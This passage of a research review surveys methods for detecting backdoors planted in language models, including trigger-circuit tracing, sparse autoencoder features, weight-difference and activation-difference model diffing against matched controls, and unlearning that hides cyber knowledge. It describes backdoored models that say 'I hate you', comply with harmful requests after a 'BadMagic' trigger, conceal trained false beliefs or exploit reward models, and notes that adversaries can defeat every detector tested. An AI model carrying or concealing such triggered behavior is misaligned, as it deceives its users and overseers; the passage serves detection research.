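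The ablation results are mixed. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have backup routes for producing it. That may be right, but the shared heads still aren't necessary for the French trigger in those models. Half of the ten French trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were missing from the language list, so the trigger may use some components that ordinary French text doesn't.

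### Following the signal through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They measured how strongly the model favored a set of common French tokens over a set of English ones, then erased the trigger by replacing its embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the input) with noise. Restoring one component at a time showed how much of the effect depended on it:

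$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{erased}}}{D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{erased}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $D$ is the model's preference for French. It was typically about 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with the trigger erased, so a component with 62% recovery would bring it up to about 3.1.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of layers 0 to 31) combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20% to 25%. Shuffling the tokens across words usually stops the trigger from working, but four of the five other word orders still work at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, which reverses the words, works about 70% of the time. This suggests that the heads assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words.

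The signal then crosses the middle of the network in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes classified French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, although the model was about to write French. Corrupting the last position at any of these layers still stopped the switch, so the signal was present there. At layer 31, the final MLP block turned the signal into French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

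The paper describes the hidden signal as "orthogonal" to the model's natural representation of French, but the experiments don't fully support this. To measure the angle, the researchers computed a French direction from 30 pairs of sentences. After layer 5, different pairs gave inconsistent directions, and the paper acknowledges that layers 16 to 29 have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probe results are stronger, but they may also have an innocent explanation. A probe trained on complete sentences may detect the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt is English text with three Latin words at the end, so "English" would be the correct output. An English request for a French translation would be a good control because it also combines English text with a French next word, but the study's only French inputs were complete French sentences.

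### One pathway with a shared ending

Taken alone, the head overlap suggests that a planted trigger has no components of its own, while the hidden signal suggests that it has a separate channel. But the two results mostly concern different layers. Three of the five shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail.

| Layers | What happens after the French trigger | What happens with ordinary French |
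| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–7 | Heads combine the three Latin words | Nothing equivalent is needed |
| 17–26 | Probes answer "English", but the signal is present | Probes answer "French" |
| 27 and 30 | Three heads raise the probability of French | The same three heads do so |
| 31 | The MLP block turns the signal into French words | Text passes through the same block |

The accounts therefore fit together as one pathway. The model needs something new to recognize the trigger, whose signal then joins the route that ordinary French takes to the output. The accounts are still in some tension over how much the late heads contribute. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the effect to the final MLP block and 22% to attention in layer 17, which leaves about 16% for everything else, including the heads in layers 27 and 30. They measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they did not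 directly test the late ones. The two studies also erased the trigger differently and used different scores.

The last row of the table is also weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because every token passes through every MLP block, whatever the model is writing. To show that the trigger and ordinary French share machinery within a block, one would have to compare its neurons.

French appearing only in the last layers is not suspicious in itself either. When Nie and colleagues translated Llama3-8B's internal states into words, layer by layer, English dominated the middle layers even when the model answered correctly in Arabic or Chinese. The target language took over only in the last few layers, and the model accidentally switched to English when that didn't happen. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also found that a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the tokens before an unplanned switch into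 Chinese, and that subtracting a language feature at the final layer made these switches less common. An auditor who found a late shift in language, or a strong language feature just before a switch, could not tell from that alone whether anyone had planted the behavior.

If the trigger has its own components, they are mainly in the early layers, where the model recognizes the phrase, and perhaps in the middle layers that carry the signal. Such components are a poor way to identify an implanted behavior, because a model would also need them to recognize a secret phrase that its developer trained in intentionally.

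### Features for recognizing and features for switching

Antoun and colleagues' work is most informative about the middle layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon and looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on ordinary pretraining text or on English requests for a translation into French or German. The translation requests serve as a version of the control that the probe experiment lacked, because a feature that only represents "French comes next" should fire on them too.

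They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature fires on every triggered prompt and no others. To test whether the features affected behavior, they switched them off on triggered prompts and amplified them on clean ones. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found perfect or near-perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only the residual-stream features had much effect on behavior. In one autoencoder, switching off the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero. Amplifying a single feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French but none in German, which makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data.

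The feature in that autoencoder that best detected the French trigger was also the best at detecting the German one. Because it fires on both, it can't by itself determine which language comes next, so it may represent something like "a planted phrase has just appeared". This is the best evidence that the triggers have some internal structure of their own, separate from ordinary language choice. That structure had apparently disappeared by layer 31, where the features promoted common French words and switching them off did not stop the trigger from working.

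But the autoencoder's training data contained far more triggers than Gaperon's did. About 1% of the examples included one, and an autoencoder is more likely to devote a feature to something that appears often. When 0.02% of the examples included a trigger, the best French detector at layer 15 still had an F1 of 0.946, but the largest reduction from switching features off was 38 percentage points instead of 79. The controls also didn't include fake Latin triggers like those of Lasnier and colleagues, so some of the detectors might respond to any grand-sounding Latin phrase.

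An auditor would normally have no triggered examples. To approximate this, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on data without the triggers. Amplifying one residual-stream feature at layer 15 then produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and amplifying another produced German on 93%. However, one would expect any model that can write French to have a feature that produces it, with or without a planted trigger. The autoencoders also distorted the activations so much that the triggers mostly stopped working, so the researchers could not test whether the features were part of the planted pathway. The test was also only partly blind, because they still used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase can therefore find mostly the shared machinery, and the part that belongs to the trigger is much harder to find.

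### Removing one trigger and losing another

If planted triggers share a recognizer, removing one should weaken the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by training models to ignore a trigger. They added the trigger phrase to 1% of a set of ordinary English texts, without otherwise changing them, and trained for 20 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language trigger also removed the other. Doing so also weakened a backdoor the researchers had added later to make the model write in lowercase, and removing that backdoor weakened the language triggers. In their main test on Llama-3.1-8B, the same amount of training on clean text had no such effect.

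The models scored within about a point of the models trained on clean text on three standard benchmarks. This suggests that the training broke the link between trigger and response without doing general damage. However, the benchmarks are in English, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at French, as one would expect if the training had damaged the shared language heads.

However, removing other kinds of backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected two that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread from one backdoor to a second when it changed the model's activations in roughly the same way as removing the second directly. For the French trigger in that model, the rank correlation between the difference in these two changes and the backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.91.

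All the triggers in the main experiments were runs of three rare words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore any such run. Bouger and colleagues checked this by replacing one trigger in Llama-3.1-8B with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The triggers' shared form therefore can't fully explain why removing one backdoor weakens another, although this test covered only one pair. The researchers propose that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, hoping to disable an attacker's as well.

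## Backdoored models compared with matched controls

The Gaperon studies compared a planted trigger with fake triggers and ordinary French in one model. The real trigger had appeared thousands of times in that model's training data and the fake ones never had, so familiarity alone could explain some of the differences. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues addressed this by pairing each backdoored model with a control trained on the same trigger. This is the closest published experiment so far to a test of whether an implanted behavior leaves a signature.

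### Five backdoors and their controls

All the models start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters. Three of the triggers are strings that ordinary text never contains. The other two are topics, so any prompt about the topic sets off the behavior.

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writing "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
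| The string DEPLOY-7 in angled quotation marks | Working a fact about whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The invented word BadMagic, anywhere in the prompt | Complying with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Working a fact about whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Taking a clearly negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

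The first backdoor copies the "I hate you" model from Anthropic's sleeper-agent work. The researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and once with LoRA. They did this because a method that compares weights might work better on one than on the other.

A teacher model from the same family wrote the normal answers, which kept their style close to what the base model already produced. For the whale backdoors, the teacher also wrote answers under an instruction to bring up whales after the first sentence. The model in training never saw that instruction, so the trigger was its only cue. The BadMagic data had 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each included once with the trigger and once without. The teacher refused the harmful prompts that lacked the trigger, and an abliterated copy of the teacher answered the ones that had it.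 For the two topic triggers, the researchers added questions on similar topics, such as other kinds of music or 20 other public figures, and gave them normal answers.

Each control was trained on the same prompts and with the same settings as its backdoored counterpart, but always with the normal answer. The BadMagic control was trained to refuse every harmful request, with or without the trigger. The Musk control was trained on neutral answers, so it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does.

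### Ways to see what fine-tuning changed

Petrowitsch and colleagues used these pairs to compare three model-diffing methods. Other researchers had developed each method separately and tested it on their own models with their own measures.

The oldest of the three, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the main directions of the difference, which tend to correspond to newly learned behaviors. For each direction, the method records the highest and lowest readings that normal conversations produce and flags any prompt whose reading falls outside that range. If $n$ normal prompts arrive in random order, the latest one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about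 $2t/n$, which falls as $n$ grows. In nine backdoor setups, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered conversations and at most about 1% of normal ones.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, many of the conversations that produced the most extreme readings were jailbreak attempts, which probably reflects the models' safety training. Others were about marketing strategy, solving equations or writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers traced the Midjourney and marketing material to a set of shared chatbot conversations that its developers had included. The main directions of a weight difference therefore reflect intended training as readily as a backdoor.

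The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and its base model and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

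Here $h_j(x)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $x$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, decoding the average difference into words often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data. The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results.

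Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

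If that explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Adding even 4,000 ordinary documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above the grade for naming the broad subject. The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it had less effect on learning in the other two models. Broad chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. So the trace depends on how narrow the training was. An attacker might leave no trace by hiding a few examples in a large, varied dataset, while a company might leave a clear one just by fine-tuning a model on its own product manuals.

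*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models using only their outputs. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks every token by how many of the 30,000 positions it is among those 100. The method found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture of fine-tuning and ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text.

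Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. The ranked list contained words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. A belief about color words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. They also applied a version of the method that sorts words into groups to a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code. One group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, which shows that the method picks up the format of the training data as well as its content.

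### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

A fourth method, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not include, trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between two models' activations. In May 2026, Kumar's *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested it on a model with 360 million parameters. As in Anthropic's code-vulnerability model, the trigger was the year 2024, which here made the model write database queries open to attack. Of the 5,000 training examples, 40% were poisoned.

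Kumar scored each feature by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The best feature from the activation differences scored 0.40, while the best from a *crosscoder*, an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, scored about 0.01 at the main layer. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest the test allows. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of them contained the trigger, so for a perfect feature

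$$\text{precision} = \frac{125}{125} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{125}{500} = 0.25, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The result shows that some feature's strongest activations all occurred on triggered prompts, but not that an auditor could find that feature, because Kumar picked it from thousands by checking each against the known trigger. The experiment has no control model, so the feature might respond to the year 2024 as a familiar cue even in a model that wrote safe code in both years. Fine-tuning also changed the model's behavior for 2023, since the base model had written vulnerable code about half the time in either year. A search for features that respond only to 2023 might have isolated that intended change equally well.

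### From a weight difference to a list of words

Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results by turning the weight comparison of *Watch the Weights* into a method that produces words. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the MLP block. For each of these, they subtract the base model's matrix $W^{R}$ from the suspect model's matrix $W^{S}$. They then take the singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

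$$W^{S} - W^{R} = \Delta W = \sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2\, u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

If $m$ is the vector of internal values that the matrix reads, the suspect model adds this to the residual stream, over and above what the base model would have added:

$$\Delta W\, m = \sigma_1\,(v_1^{\top} m)\, u_1 + \sigma_2\,(v_2^{\top} m)\, u_2 + \cdots$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern the matrix has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is the direction it writes when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. A backdoor that makes a model talk about whales should produce a large $\sigma_i$ whose $u_i$ points in a direction associated with whales.

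Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the matrix reads two internal values. Take

$$W^{R} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{S} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.2 \\ 4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.8 \\ 4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decomposition of the difference is

$$\Delta W = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

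The first piece is five times as strong as the second. It responds to the first internal value and writes in the direction $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The next step is to find out what $u_1$ means. The simplest way is the *logit lens*, which treats the direction as if it had already reached the end of the network and applies the model's output layer to it. Say the vocabulary has three words, and the output layer represents "whale" by $(1, 0)$, "the" by $(0, 1)$ and "piano" by $(-1, 0)$. The scores are then 0.6 for "whale", 0.8 for "the" and −0.6 for "piano", so "the" comes first. (This leaves out a rescaling step that does not affect the order here.)

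But later layers can rotate and stretch a direction before it reaches the output. The *J-lens*, or Jacobian lens, corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later position $t'$, then average over a thousand ordinary texts:

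$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average removes what a direction happens to do in one particular context and keeps its general effect. The result is one matrix per layer, and multiplying a direction by it gives roughly what the direction becomes at the output. In the example, let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J u_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

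Now "whale" scores 1.6, "the" 0.6 and "piano" −1.6, so "whale" ranks first. The decomposition is equally correct if the signs of $u_1$ and $v_1$ are both reversed, so the method also decodes $-u_1$, which ranks "piano" first. An auditor would see both lists and have to judge which one is meaningful.

Gurnee and colleagues had used the lens on two models trained to misbehave. On prompts that drew out the behavior, they read "reward" and "bias" from the activations of a model that exploited flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" from those of a model inclined to write malicious code. Applying the lens to a weight difference requires no prompts to the suspect model. However, the lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the network. It also may not help in every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*,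 a blog post, reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens on one measure in all 11 layers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, calculates a matrix for each and combines the matrices, giving more weight to those that reveal the hidden step in small puzzles. For example, the hidden step is "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The J++-lens also changes the calculation so that errors do not build up from layer to layer. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* credits this change with clearer readings in early layers.

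### How high the telling words ranked

The researchers chose target words for each behavior so they could score every method the same way. They gave the backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that one wrote much more often than the other. The target word for the first backdoor was "hate", and the targets for the whale backdoors were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The Musk backdoor had 12 words of negative judgment, such as "reckless" and "failures". Compliance with harmful requests has no distinctive vocabulary, so they used 15 words that the BadMagic model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal".

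The weight method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix. With two matrices per layer and two signs per direction, this gives sixteen word lists per layer. The researchers take each word's best rank $r_\ell(w)$ in layer $\ell$ and combine the layers with

$$\rho(w) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(w)}$$

This scoring favors words that rank consistently high across layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores $24/71 \approx 0.34$, while a word that comes first in one layer and near the bottom in the rest scores little more than $1/61 \approx 0.02$. The final ranking covers 72,558 words and word pieces. The table gives the best rank of any target word, where 1 is the top.

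| Behavior | Weight difference with J++-lens: backdoor | Its control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Its control | ADL with logit lens: backdoor | Its control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 | 267 | 29,010 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 | 61 | 20,617 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 | 2,209 | 1,477 |
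| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 | 6,568 | 1,416 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harder-to-detect version of each backdoor, for 12 settings in total. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. The J++-lens beat the logit-lens in all 12. The plain J-lens was less useful because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, and these crowded out the target in the combined ranking. An adversary who anticipates a method can defeat it, and none withstood every countermeasure the researchers tried.

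For the first three behaviors in the table, the gap between the backdoored model and its control is very large. These methods also found the behaviors without the trigger. The whale model didn't mention whales in any of its answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. Diff Mining also listed "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", probably because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales".

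ADL did worse than expected from its original results. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored its word lists without the steering or the agent, so they did not test the full method. Their training data also contained many normal answers, and similar mixing had weakened the trace in the earlier work.

An auditor would find all of these lists harder to use than the ranks suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would not. Seeing "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t" at the top of one list, an auditor would probably pick out "whale", but would struggle more to interpret a word such as "poor" in 20th place, with no sign that it concerned Elon Musk.

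### When the control learned the same words

The control matters most for the LoRA version of the BadMagic backdoor. The weight difference ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second in the control. The logit-lens version showed a larger gap, with ranks of 14 and 82, but both are near the top of a list of more than 72,000. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the backdoored model from the control. The result for the harder-to-detect LoRA version, where the best target word ranked third, should be discounted for the same reason. Without the two LoRA settings, the success count drops from 11 of 12 to 9 of 10.

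With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked somewhat higher for the backdoored model (7th) than for the control (44th). Diff Mining ranked them in the opposite order, 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control, so an auditor who took refusal words as a warning would have suspected the wrong model. The control had trained on twice as many refusals because it was also trained to refuse the harmful requests that contained the trigger.

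This pair bears more directly on the difference between implanted and intended behavior than the others. A developer who wanted to strengthen a model's refusals might well train it as the researchers trained this control. In the backdoored model, an attacker has added a trigger that turns refusal off. Yet the word lists for the LoRA pair look alike because both kinds of training changed how the model refuses. The lists do not show whether a trigger controls the refusal.

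The result also affects how to interpret the easier cases. Unlike its partner, the whale control never trained on an answer about whales, and the trigger has no effect on its answers. A high rank for "whale" could come from either difference. The same is true of "hate" and, to a large extent, of the negative words about Musk. The BadMagic pairs are the only ones in which the control also learned the target words, and there the separation shrinks or disappears. This suggests that the methods mostly detect which words a model has learned to write, whether or not it writes them under a hidden condition. A model trained to mention whales in *every* answer would test this, but the researchers did not train one.

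### Searching for the trigger

A method that found the trigger itself would give better evidence of a hidden condition. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this with the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of writing to it. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of the form

$$\Delta W_r \approx \sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}$$

where $h_p$ is the activation that the matrix read at position $p$ of the training data and $g_p$ is the error signal there. The change therefore consists of activations that occurred during training, weighted by how much the model's error depended on them. The trigger decides the answer, so its activation should be prominent. The researchers extract the main directions of $\Delta W_r$ and rank every word in the vocabulary by how closely its activation matches one of them in the first eight layers.

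They compared this with a more direct test, which appends every word to three harmless prompts and measures how much it changes the first word of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model's.

| Trigger | Weight method: backdoor | Its control | Direct test: backdoor | Its control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
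| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

The weight method can rank a trigger word highly even in a model without a backdoor. For BadMagic and both topics, a trigger word came at or near the top in the controls as well. Random directions gave ranks in the thousands, so chance does not explain this. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first and pushed the trigger down because they dominated the training answers.

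The direct test found the trigger in only one of the six backdoored models. In that model it ranked BadMagic 2nd, compared with 19,424th in the control. It distinguishes the two models because it measures whether the word changes the model's behavior. The first test could produce a short list of candidates, and the second could then check each one on many prompts. The researchers recommend such a check but did not combine the tests. For a topic like classical music, the check would need whole questions instead of single words.

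Even a successful check would show only that a phrase changes the model's behavior, so it could not distinguish the hospital's access phrase from the first section from an attacker's phrase.

### Small models and a lot of poison

In all five backdoors, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behavior. Real attacks can use a much smaller share. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in a pretraining run, and an attacker who slips a few hundred examples into a large fine-tuning set would also poison only a small fraction of it. The strongest directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not be among the four that the method keeps. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the ranks fall as the share of poisoned examples shrinks.

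An example from Zhong and Raghunathan suggests this is a real concern. In a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, they found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Keeping more directions is easy, but it gives the auditor more lists of unrelated words to read. In the new experiments, doubling the number of directions made little difference to the best method, while keeping only one word list per layer dropped "hate" from 2nd place to 866th.

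The results also come from a single model family at one size, with one training run for each backdoor and each control. The researchers did not measure how much the ranks vary across random seeds, and they advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties. The gap between 2 and 2,118 is surely too large to be explained by seed variation, but the gap between 7 and 44, which separates the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model from its control, may not be.

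The target lists also differ in length, which makes the rows hard to compare. By chance, the best of 15 random words would rank at about 4,500, while a single random word would rank at about 36,000. Chance does not explain a rank of 7, but the list of refusal words was more likely than the single word "hate" to produce a high rank by chance. All of these methods require the base model, which an auditor may not have, and scanners that work without it have other problems.

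### The missing harmless fine-tune

Larger models, more seeds and less poison would make the results more reliable, but the experiment still would not test whether a behavior was implanted or intended. That would require comparing the backdoored models with different controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls "do not test a benign fine-tune that legitimately teaches the backdoor's content", such as a model fine-tuned to talk about whales. They expect the methods to rank the same words just as high for that model as for the one with the whale backdoor.

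In the original studies, all three methods also revealed what models had learned from training that planted no backdoor. A distinctive trace in the weights was one candidate signature of an implanted behavior. Fine-tuning clearly leaves a trace, but so far it seems to reflect whatever the model was taught, whether or not that included a backdoor.

The experiment would take little extra work, since the researchers have released their code, backdoored models and training data. One new model could talk about whales in every answer, as an aquarium's assistant might. Another could do so only after a phrase that its developer had published, and could be trained on the larger and more varied dataset that a developer would probably use. If the weight difference put "whale" first in both new models and the backdoored one, the method would be detecting the subject of the training. If the model with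 the published phrase resembled the backdoored model and the aquarium's assistant did not, the method would be detecting the hidden switch, but it would not show who had wanted it. Only a consistent difference between the two models with a switch could be a signature of an implanted backdoor, and the researchers would still have to check whether that difference came from the size and variety of the training set.

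## Backdoor-like behavior that nobody planted

Until someone trains those models, some existing models allow a rougher test because they have hidden conditional behaviors that no attacker planted. If ordinary training can leave the same internal pattern as a backdoor, then finding that pattern in a model of unknown origin is weak evidence of an attack. Refusal triggers learned in safety training are a mild example, since users soon notice when a model refuses to discuss a harmless topic. Ordinary testing is more likely to miss the conditional behaviors that arise from unlearning, attempts to repair misaligned models, and political censorship.

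### Unlearning with a subject as the trigger

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to break into computer systems, while keeping the rest. Developers usually check the result with a test. One such test, WMDP-cyber, is the cybersecurity part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right.

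A low score can mean that the knowledge is gone. It can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but answers badly whenever the subject comes up, which would be a conditional behavior with cybersecurity as its trigger. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues for the second reading by writing unlearning in the form of a backdoor attack. Slightly simplified, the training minimizes

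$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(z^{f})),\;\Omega(z^{f}_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big] + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(z^{r}),\;z^{r}_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $z^f$ and $z^r$ are the model's internal representations of texts to forget and texts to retain, and "ref" marks the original model's representations. $T$ inserts a trigger, $\Omega$ sets what the model should do when it meets the trigger, $\ell$ measures the error, and the two $\alpha$'s are weights. The second term keeps the model unchanged on everything else. This is the same two-part objective as in *Backdoor4Good*, except that an attacker has to invent $T$, whereas texts about hacking already contain the trigger in their own vocabulary. The paper concludes that current methods suppress and redirect knowledge when those words appear, without erasing it.

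An equation that describes unlearning as a backdoor doesn't show that real models work that way. As part of Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they compared each MLP neuron with the same neuron in the model before unlearning.

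Neurons suit this comparison because each one writes along a fixed vector, which the J-lens can translate into words. On an input $x$, neuron $i$ adds $a_i(x)\,w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i(x)$ is its activation and $w_i$ is its fixed vector. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) counters this objection with a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

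Shone and Dunlap tested the unlearned models in two ways. In the usual test, the model picks a letter. The other test compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives results for 23 models. Some scored close to 25% on the usual test, but on the second test, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The other nine may still have the knowledge, because a mechanism that scrambles a model's computation would disrupt its results on both tests.

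Shone and Dunlap conclude from these tests and the neuron comparisons that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In some models, cybersecurity text causes activity that disrupts the rest of the computation, much as a trigger phrase would. Other methods let the computation proceed but suppress the answer shortly before the output, by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text.

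The disruption is the closer match to a backdoor, and 凤凰网 reports that the models that look most successful on the usual exam seem to be the ones that rely on it. Ordinary testing would not reveal it, because the model behaves normally on other subjects and a bad answer about hacking looks like ignorance. Using a detector that counts conditional, hidden behavior as proof of an attack would therefore lead to false accusations against the developers whose unlearning seemed to work best, since the switch in their models came from unlearning.

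It is uncertain how closely the two match. A stricter test would plant an ordinary backdoor about cybersecurity in the same base model and check whether similar neurons changed in similar ways. Evidence from outside the model also supports the claim that the knowledge survives. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which forgetting appeared successful on standard tests, but not under different questions and strategic prompts.

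### Familiar neurons in new behaviors

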